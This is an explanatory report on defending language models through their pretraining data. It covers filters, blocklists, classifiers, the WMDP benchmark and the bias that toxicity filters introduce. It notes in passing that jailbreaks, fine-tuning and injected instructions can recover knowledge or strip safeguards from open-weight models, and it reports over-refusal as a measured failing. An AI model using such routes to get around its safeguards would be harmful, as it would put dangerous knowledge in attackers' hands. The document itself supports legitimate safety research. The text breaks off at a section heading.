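# Filtering and adding to pretraining data for language model safety, and the cost in capability

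## What does it mean to defend a model through its pretraining data?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, and most of the information it can later provide about history, medicine or explosives comes from that collection. Defending a model through its pretraining data means changing the collection so that the finished model is safer. Developers can delete pages that explain how to grow a pathogen, blank out individual sentences, or add dialogues in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request.

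Such changes also make a model less capable. A paper on how viruses cross between species gives a would-be attacker and a vaccine researcher the same information, and a model trained without it is less useful to both. Public research on this trade-off began late. In its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, its 2025 study of filtering, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI attributed the delay to the cost of pretraining, which kept most academics out, and to companies' reluctance to reveal their methods to competitors and copyright lawyers.

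### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that does come next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Over a text of N tokens the average loss is

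L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

An optimisation procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower L. The formula for L is the same whether the text is a recipe for bread or for nerve gas.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes by far the longest, weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Midtraining comes next and gives more weight to high-quality or specialised text such as mathematics and code. The term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, while other papers use the terms "annealing"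 or "cooldown". Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example dialogues, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

Pretraining supplied about 97% of the tokens used to train the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data for every stage. That version was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and 50 billion more in a stage of long documents, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for the family's post-training. The stages overlap in content, though, because the midtraining mix already contained instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

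### Why refusals leave the knowledge in place

Much of the safety behaviour that users see comes from post-training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, which is different from removing what it knows.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where models store facts before and after post-training. The researchers ran a true statement through a model ("The city of Paris is in France") and recorded its internal activations at every layer and token. They then ran a false version and copied in the recorded activations, one position at a time. A position helped store the fact if copying its activation shifted the model's output from false towards true. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the maps of where facts were stored in the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher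 on all seven sets of statements. The internal pattern associated with refusal did change. The statements were harmless facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words, so the result applies to knowledge about weapons only by analogy.

A newer experiment closes part of that gap. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two assistants, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Without answer options, the models refused many of the questions, Llama far more often than Qwen. Given four options, they almost never refused, and they chose correctly about as often on questions they had mostly refused as on questions they had never refused, so they had the knowledge even when they refused to answer.

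Teaching a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, can bring that knowledge out, and so can further training. EleutherAI argues for changing the pretraining data because even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help an attacker with something it never learned.

### Knowledge, propensities and values

That argument concerns dangerous knowledge, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which the developer wants the model to lack. A developer may also want to weaken a propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in some way, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. Withholding knowledge does little to help with this, because any fluent model has the vocabulary for insults, and complying with a harmful request takes no special information.

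O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, that this difference determines where filtering can work. On their account, precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, which a filter can remove. Propensities don't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from almost any kind of text. This would explain why their own filtering succeeded in biology while other groups had disappointing results with toxic text.

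The remaining aim is to shape an assistant's values, the principles its behaviour follows in cases nobody wrote a rule for. O'Brien and colleagues count this among the propensities, but values deserve separate treatment because deleting data can do little to shape them. Removing stories of treacherous machines does not supply a description of a trustworthy one, so someone has to write that description and add it to the data.

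Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company behind a closed model can screen requests, block answers, suspend accounts and fix a fault for all users at once. Once the weights are public, as Bengio and colleagues explain, outsiders can train the model to stop refusing, the developer cannot reliably monitor what they do with the result, and nobody can recall the copies. Most attackers would not need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to run.

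The developer still controls what the model learned before release. The framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences available. It also acknowledges that a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had raised another objection, that users can restore the missing knowledge by further training. How much training that takes has to be determined by experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as the state of the art for making models resist such modification, but says researchers do not yet understand which types of capability it works for.

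### Seven ways to treat one document

Suppose a crawler, a program that collects web pages, brings back a 1,000-token memoir by a retired ship fumigator. Of these tokens, 800 describe how crews cleared grain ships of rats and weevils. Another 150 explain how to make veltrine, a fictional gas that kills people as readily as rats. The last 50 are foul-mouthed insults aimed at the port inspectors.

The developer can **keep** the page. All 1,000 tokens then count towards the loss, and the model learns something about grain ships, how to make veltrine and how to insult an inspector. This happens by default whenever a filter misses a page. A developer may also keep the page deliberately, on the theory that a model must be trained on abuse to recognise it.

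The bluntest remedy is to **drop** the page, which removes the recipe and the abuse along with the 800 harmless tokens. Other text usually replaces it, so the model trains for just as long. If three other sites carry the same recipe and the filter misses one, the model may still learn it.

A developer who wants to keep the text about the grain ships can **mask the loss** on the 150 dangerous tokens. Each token gets a factor mᵢ, equal to 0 inside the recipe and 1 elsewhere, and training minimises −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The model still reads the recipe as context for what follows, but it isn't trained to predict it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that a model may form useful internal representations of text that it only reads. The paper's alternative is to replace each dangerous token with a marker for hidden text, so that the model never sees the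 recipe, though this leaves a gap in the middle of the story.

Another language model could **rewrite** the page, replacing the recipe with "the crew mixed the gas on board, a practice the port later banned" and the insults with a complaint. This keeps the history in readable form, but the developer has to pay for the rewriting and rely on the model to remove everything dangerous without inventing anything.

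**Tagging** the page means putting a short label in front of it that marks the text as harmful. The model learns to predict recipes and abuse after the label, and the developer leaves the label out when the model is deployed. **Annotating** the page means adding a comment in ordinary language, such as a note after the recipe saying that veltrine has killed dock workers and that nobody should pass on instructions for making it. The model then learns the dangerous text together with a judgement on it.

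Finally, the developer can leave the memoir alone and **offset** it with new text, such as an article on gas safety in ports or a dialogue in which a user asks for the veltrine recipe and the assistant declines and explains why.

Tagging, annotating and offsetting can shape a model's propensities and values, but they are a poor way to keep knowledge out of it because the harmful information stays in the training data. Tagging is even weaker for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can type the label into the prompt.

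### Safety filters and quality filters

Every developer of a large model filters its data, usually for reasons that have little to do with safety. Quality filtering aims to improve capability by picking the text from which a model will learn most. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. Some are simple rules, such as discarding a page if its average word is shorter than three letters or longer than ten, or if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates. Others are classifiers, small models that score each page, for example by its educational value. The survey treats classifiers for toxic text or sensitive personal information separately, because they flag content that is unwanted even when it is well written.

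Filtering for quality can work against filtering for safety. A clear review article on engineering viruses would score well for educational value, but a biosecurity filter should catch it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives indirect evidence of this conflict. Its experiments needed models with some knowledge of biomedicine, and models trained on FineWeb, a general web collection, did poorly on the relevant tests even at 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers switched to a version of FineWeb that a classifier had selected for educational value, to get enough biomedical text into the training data. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore raise the share of dangerous knowledge in the data.

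Developers can also use the word "safety" to cover different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of sexual content, personal data and duplicate pages under safety filtering, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Removing duplicates is a standard quality step too, but Beam's developers do it here to reduce memorisation.

### How researchers measure the effects

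Researchers test models for dangerous knowledge without publishing it by asking about closely related facts, called proxy knowledge. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on having specialists write four-choice questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and had at least two experts from different organisations check each one. They report 4,157 questions, while Epifantsev and colleagues use 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model could help one, since it may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

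Researchers use MMLU, a four-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics, to measure how much capability a defence removes. They often split the results. O'Brien and colleagues report results for the 53 subjects without biology, to detect general damage, and separate results for school and college biology, to see whether harmless knowledge close to the targeted material survives. The models' overall scores matter when interpreting these results, because much of the research concerns models far weaker than those in use. The unfiltered comparison model in *Deep Ignorance* scores 45.7% on MMLU, whereas Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights, scores 86.4%.

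Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, which is the baseline for a model that knows nothing. But a model can score higher without knowing the subject by using clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the questions. The team therefore discarded the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. On a test of that size, 19 out of 20 random guessers would score between about 22% and 28%.

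They also used cloze questions, which hide the options. The model sees only the question, and the researchers compute how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log p(aⱼ | question, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Since the model cannot compare the options, it has fewer clues to exploit, so a score near 25% on cloze questions is better evidence that it lacks the knowledge than the same score on multiple choice. Some questions, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, cannot be converted to cloze form, which left 1,076 of the 1,273.

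Perplexity can be measured without test questions. It is the exponential of the average loss on a chosen text, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. A good filter should raise perplexity on text about the subject it removes and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Perplexity is comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

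Researchers measure propensities by counting behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, and it depends heavily on how many tries the attacker has. An attack that works one time in ten succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. When Bengio and colleagues chart attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads, they count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests, such as a farmer's question about airing out a fumigated barn, that the model turns down. A model that never learned the veltrine recipe may still agree to give it and then get it wrong, and whether that counts as a successful attack depends on who or what grades the answer.

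## How does a filter decide which text is harmful?

The pretraining data for *Deep Ignorance* came to about 410 million documents, so the filtering had to be automated. Most safety filters compute a score for each document, such as a count of suspicious words or an estimated probability of harm, and remove those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful text that the filter removes. It usually also lowers precision, the share of removed text that is harmful, because the filter removes more harmless text.

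The amount of computation available limits how good the score can be. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, and about six for each token it trains on. Running a model over the whole training set once therefore takes about a third as much computation as training a model of that size. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Reading every document with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model about ten times as large, would have taken about two and a half times the computation of a training run. A classifier with 149 million weights could read the same text with about 0.5% of the computation of that run. Developers therefore use methods that need little computation on all the text, and use large models only on a small part of it or to label examples for training a smaller classifier.

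### Web addresses and word lists

The filters that need the least computation look up a page's web address in a list of banned sites, without analyzing the page's text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter with a list of 4.6 million domains, nearly all pornographic, which a French university maintains for blocking websites. The list matched 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages. The researchers inspected the sites with the most matches and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than 100 entries were mistaken, but these sites had so many pages that they made up a significant part of what the list removed.

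The RefinedWeb team also searched the addresses for telltale words. Words on a short, strict list led to a ban even inside a longer string, because some sites break words up to avoid detection. Milder words, such as "webcam", led to a ban only if at least two of them appeared. The team left "ass" off the strict list because it occurs in "massachusetts".

A web address is little help in finding dangerous knowledge, since a paper on enhancing a virus may be on the same website as thousands of harmless ones. A filter can search the text itself for words on a list, and remove a page for a single match or require several. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often a document mentions names connected with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, relative to its length.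 A filter based on this density keeps a long memoir that mentions veltrine once. It would still flag a history of the veltrine ban, which names the gas in every paragraph, and miss a recipe that calls the gas "the usual mixture".

The choice of word list determines which harms a filter targets. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two published lists on samples of English web text. One mostly matched words about pornography. The other, a list of hate-speech terms, mostly matched words about race and women, and its five most frequent matches included the harmless phrase "married to".

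Researchers can accept such errors if they only need to be sure that a topic is gone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter tuned for recall in an experiment on how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the paper calls the approach likely unsuitable for production training runs.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A classifier learns its own criteria from documents that someone has labelled harmful or harmless. Of the common types, fastText needs the least computation. It learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these over the document and converts the average into a probability. The averaging discards most of the word order. "The inspectors condemned the crew" and "the crew condemned the inspectors" contain the same words and nearly the same pairs, so fastText barely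 distinguishes them.

An encoder is a small neural network that represents each word based on the words around it, so it can use context that fastText loses. It is also far slower. In *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022), fastText classified a gigabyte of web text in 42 seconds, while DistilBERT, a compact encoder, took six and a half hours.

Both classifiers failed in the same way. Jansen and colleagues had trained them on tweets and scored them by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

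F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On tweets held back for testing, fastText scored 89% and DistilBERT 91%. On the gigabyte of web text, they flagged 75% and 79% of documents as harmful, although only 23 of the documents were already labelled harmful. The researchers blamed the difference between tweets and web pages, and retrained fastText on pornographic web pages and harmless documents. It scored 91% on the new test set but still flagged 65% of the web text, probably because the harmful examples came from a web crawl and the harmless ones from cleaner sources such as Wikipedia and film subtitles, so a classifier could do well on the test by learning to recognise web pages.

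Classifiers for the same harm can also flag different text. In the web samples that Stranisci and Hardmeier studied, a fastText model for hate speech flagged 2,649 sentences, and the popular tool profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of these.

Later encoders, trained on text from the web itself, have done better. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label three million web pages and used 253,000 of them to train HarmFormer, an encoder with 149 million weights. On held-out pages, its precision was 88% and its recall was 81%. These figures measure how closely HarmFormer agrees with GPT-4o, so they don't count the mistakes it learned from GPT-4o.

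### Large models as judges

A developer can also write a definition of harmful text and ask a large language model to apply it. This needs no training examples, but the result depends heavily on the model. Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 web pages that two specialists had labelled. With GPT-4o, 87% of the pages flagged as harmful were harmful, and the prompt caught 79% of all the harmful pages. It caught 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with the smaller Gemma 2 27B, and only 3% with a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1. The team had refined the wording on GPT-4o, so a developer who switches to another model has to tune and test the prompt again.

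Holdout loss uses large models without asking them for a verdict. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduced it for choosing useful training examples, by subtracting one model's loss on an example from another's. Chen and colleagues adapted it to find dangerous text. They trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and compared it with the base model from which it came:

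score(x) = L_base(x) − L_canary(x)

L is the average loss per token. Suppose a page on nerve agents has a loss of 2.6 under the base model and 1.9 under the canary, while a cookie notice has a loss of 1.2 under both. The nerve-agent page scores 2.6 − 1.9 = 0.7, and the cookie notice scores 0. If the filter used only the canary's loss, it would rank the cookie notice as more harmful, because the cookie notice has the lower loss.

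The method requires reading every document twice, and the canary detects only harmful text that resembles its training data. Jansen and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with a simpler version. They trained a small statistical language model on pornographic pages alone and flagged any document with a perplexity below 13.51. The model had an F1 of 99% on test data and flagged a plausible 1% of ordinary web text. It found all 28 documents that already carried an adult label in a file that had supplied some of its training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file not used in training.

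### The two-stage filter in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues combined a blocklist with an encoder, so that the encoder had to read only a small part of the data. To build the blocklist, they started from 24,453 biology papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of knowledge a model should not have. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from 15,231 of these papers, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses", "viral assembly", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

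Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass at once. They made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the midtraining documents. The rest can go to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from the encoder ModernBERT. Because dangerous knowledge can also turn up outside journal papers, the team trained the classifier on the labelled papers, versions of them that a Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and about 75,000 web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

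ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer documents into chunks. It removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, which makes long documents more likely to be removed by mistake. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated 1.05% probability of dangerous content was enough for removal. At this threshold, the filter removed about 5% of the midtraining documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

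The "strong" filter is the simpler of the team's two main filters. It used only the blocklist in both stages of training and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but added ModernBERT in midtraining. ModernBERT cleared almost half of the documents that the blocklist had caught, which reduced the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with others that ModernBERT had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text similar.

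Filtering took little computation compared with training. Applying both stages to all the data would add 0.83% to the computation of a training run, and the weak filter added 0.61%. These figures exclude the blocklist search, which runs on ordinary processors and needs very little computation. About half of the 0.83% goes to generating synthetic training documents for the classifier, which is done only once, and less than a third goes to running ModernBERT on the escalated documents. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because they need more computation per token to train while the classifier's computation per token stays the same.

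The filter's accuracy is much less certain. On labelled test sets, the blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous documents, and 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. More than a third of the documents in these sets were dangerous, a far higher share than on the web. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. In samples of what the filters removed, they found an article on how the Omicron variant affected oil prices, a text on drought monitoring and many harmless posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They concluded that the false-positive rate was probably high.

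The papers behind the blocklist include those that specialists used to write the WMDP questions. This gave the filter an advantage, because the blocklist targets the test's vocabulary. A developer without such a collection of papers for the danger in question would have to build one.

### Why most removed documents can be harmless

Harmful documents are rare, and this makes precision hard to achieve even with an accurate classifier. If a share π of all documents is harmful, and the classifier catches a share r of these and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

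precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a hypothetical collection of 500 million documents, 0.1%, or 500,000, are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 475,000 of them. It also removes almost 5 million harmless documents, 1% of the other 499.5 million, so its precision is about 9%.

A word list can first select the documents that the classifier checks. If the list performs like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, it passes on 8.42% of the documents, or 42.1 million, including 98% of the harmful ones. The classifier then checks 490,000 harmful and 41.6 million harmless documents. It removes 465,500 of the harmful ones and about 416,000 of the harmless ones, which raises precision to about 53%.

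| Invented filter | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 475,000 | 4,995,000 | 9% | 25,000 |
| Word list alone | 490,000 | 41,610,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Word list, then classifier | 465,500 | 416,100 | 53% | 34,500 |
| Word list, then classifier with 10% false positives | 465,500 | 4,161,000 | 10% | 34,500 |

However, the filter has lower recall than the classifier alone, because it removes a document only if both stages flag it. It leaves about 34,500 harmful documents in the data, while the classifier alone leaves 25,000.

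The 53% precision assumes, optimistically, that the classifier's false-positive rate is still 1% on the escalated documents. The word list has already let through easy cases such as recipes and football reports, and many of the remaining documents are virology abstracts and pandemic news. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless documents that remain, precision falls to about 10%, as the last row shows.

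Low precision need not do much damage overall, because five million documents are only 1% of this collection and a developer with enough web text can replace them. But the losses are concentrated in the subjects closest to the dangerous material.

### Anthropic's comparison of six classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first measured the density of dangerous names, and the second used a fastText model. The third used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The fourth prompted a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written set of rules (a "constitution"), and the fifth used a different prompt that focused on another aspect of the danger. The sixth, holdout loss, also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

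The team had no labelled documents, so it generated some. For harmful documents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests answered questions from WMDP. For harmless ones, the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The prompted large model had the highest F1 on these documents, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. The team did not score the density method because it targets only some of the harmful material.

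Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining set, so the researchers scanned the set with the small model and tried two additions. The first was to also remove documents with a high density of dangerous names, which brought no consistent improvement. The second was to have the prompted large model check what the small model had flagged. To judge the filters, the team trained new models on the filtered data. The small classifier alone reduced these models' scores on dangerous questions. With the large model as a second step, the scores were slightly higher than with no filtering, even though two classifiers that had both done well on the test should have made a precise filter, as in the invented example.

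A second step like this can only return documents to the training data, and the result suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned many of the documents that mattered. Chen and colleagues think this probably happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. The synthetic documents were all answers to exam questions, written by versions of one model, and a classifier could tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones largely by topic. A real document may be a scanned manual, a forum thread or a thesis with one dangerous chapter. The team also suggests that harm is too subtle to define in a simple prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from examples. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

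An F1 score on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will work. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the intended target, but this check can reveal only false positives. Finding what a filter has missed is harder, particularly if the same classifier chooses the test material. *DETER* (2026), a study of removing medical knowledge from small models, acknowledges this problem. Its classifier selected the medical text to remove and also sorted some of the test text into medical and non-medical, so if it overlooked a branch of medicine, that part of the test might not reveal the mistake. The study used outside benchmarks as a partial check.

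### Context, language and disagreement

Much of the text that mentions harmful things is about preventing or reporting them. Mendu and colleagues therefore sorted pages into three groups: safe, "topical" (such as a guide to recovering from an eating disorder) and "toxic" (such as a page that promotes one). In FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, they labelled 3.9% of pages toxic and 10.6% topical. A filter that removed pages based only on their subject would remove almost three harmless topical pages for every toxic one.

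Their own classifiers had the most trouble with news reports that repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it. HarmFormer had 92% precision on sexual content but only 59% on hate and violence, where it also missed more than half of the toxic pages. A court report on a veltrine poisoning would be hard to classify for the same reason.

Filters make further errors in languages other than English. Mendu and colleagues studied only English, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their filter removed harmless translation exercises because ModernBERT's training examples were all in English. Address lists also have gaps. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how its team supplemented the French university's list with rules that blocked a whole site if enough of its pages contained banned expressions or the names of dating sites. The team prioritized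 catching as many harmful sites as possible, and the list included many harmless ones.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages. The developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. Using a fixed percentage avoids the need for a score threshold that is equally strict in Polish and Chinese, but it removes the same share of documents whether a language's web pages are mostly polite or mostly abusive.

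Even careful readers disagree about what is harmful. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience, labelled the test pages for Mendu and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Mendu and colleagues add that standards vary between cultures. For example, a page recommending head massages may offend readers who consider the head sacred. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that, for scientific facts with both good and bad uses, what matters is how the finished model behaves towards its users, which a classifier can't determine from the training text alone.

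These judgements affect who appears in the data. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, partly because it removed many sentences about pornographic actresses. A quality filter that kept only text resembling Wikipedia discarded 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

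The same tools can remove text for political reasons. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that blocking domains and keywords is enough to remove a specific fact or historical event from the training data. Removing a viewpoint takes a classifier, and better language models are making classifiers easier to build. If a censor filters a public dataset, other developers who train models on it unknowingly inherit the omission.

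## Does removing toxic text make a model less toxic, and at what cost?

Models trained on less toxic text write less toxic text, but the effect is gradual. In the main studies, halving the toxic output usually required removing about 40% of the data or more, and heavily filtered models became worse at recognising abuse. The filters also removed a lot of harmless writing by and about minorities. Most of this research dates from 2021 to 2023 and used models with about 1.5 billion weights or fewer, which are far weaker than today's assistants.

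### The C4 word list

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google built to train a model called T5. Google discarded every page that contained even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated the collection without the word list and compared the two versions. The list had removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the pages it removed were on average about three times as long as those it kept. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

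Of the identities Dodge and colleagues checked, pages mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. They also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets, which is only a rough guide to dialect on web pages. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They advised developers not to use blocklists on web data.

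*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) proposed filtering by conditional likelihood instead of by word lists. Conditional likelihood is the probability that a language model gives to one piece of text when it follows another.

### Early attempts to detoxify models

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested data filtering directly. They scored pages with the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on labelled online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, which its makers define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The team trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on C4, and others on C4 without the pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The mildest filter removed 15% of the pages and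 the strictest 78%.

Each model then continued every prompt in a large set 25 times, and the researchers counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. For the model trained on all of C4, these were 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of harmless ones. The mildest filter lowered these figures to 63% and 28%, and the strictest to 41% and 17%. If all the toxic prompts were equally likely to produce a continuation scoring above 0.5, the 87% figure would mean that about 8% of single continuations did so, and the 41% figure about 2%.

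Filtering the output worked better than filtering the data. The team generated up to four continuations from the model trained on all of C4 and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one, which lowered the toxicity figures to 31% and 5% without retraining. Output filtering did better even though the comparison favoured the data filters, because the team used the Perspective API both to filter the training data and to grade the results. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the output filter.

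Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic. But after the strongest measures, they often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that the Perspective API still gave some texts. Detoxification also raised the models' loss, particularly on text by or about marginalised groups.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern when they detoxified GPT-2 after it had been trained. One method, which steers the output with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

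Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments that all these methods depend on. Annotators who are unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also tend to name the group they target, so a classifier learns to associate the group's name with toxicity. Xu and colleagues did not test pretraining filters, but a filter that relies on similar labels is likely to make similar mistakes.

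### Whom newer filters affect

Some filters remove text about certain groups of people more often than others. In the web samples of Stranisci and Hardmeier, the Perspective API removed few mentions of people and treated the four groups compared about equally, removing between 0.11% and 0.13% of the mentions of each. A fastText toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of the mentions of Western men. The hate-speech list removed 0.9% of the mentions of women whom the study calls "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans, and 0.4% of the mentions of Western men.

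Outsiders can rarely check how a particular model's filter behaves. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less willing to publish their filters or describe them in detail. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, covers filtering in one short paragraph.

In a newer audit that looked more closely at gender and origin, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 72,659 web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The hate-speech list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it has no terms specific to transgender people. These percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they do not show what share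 of all writing about transgender people a filter would remove.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. These included a reviewer's praise for a drag-queen character. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share worth keeping may be lower across all flagged text. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that a separate moderation model classed as toxic or demeaning.

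### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

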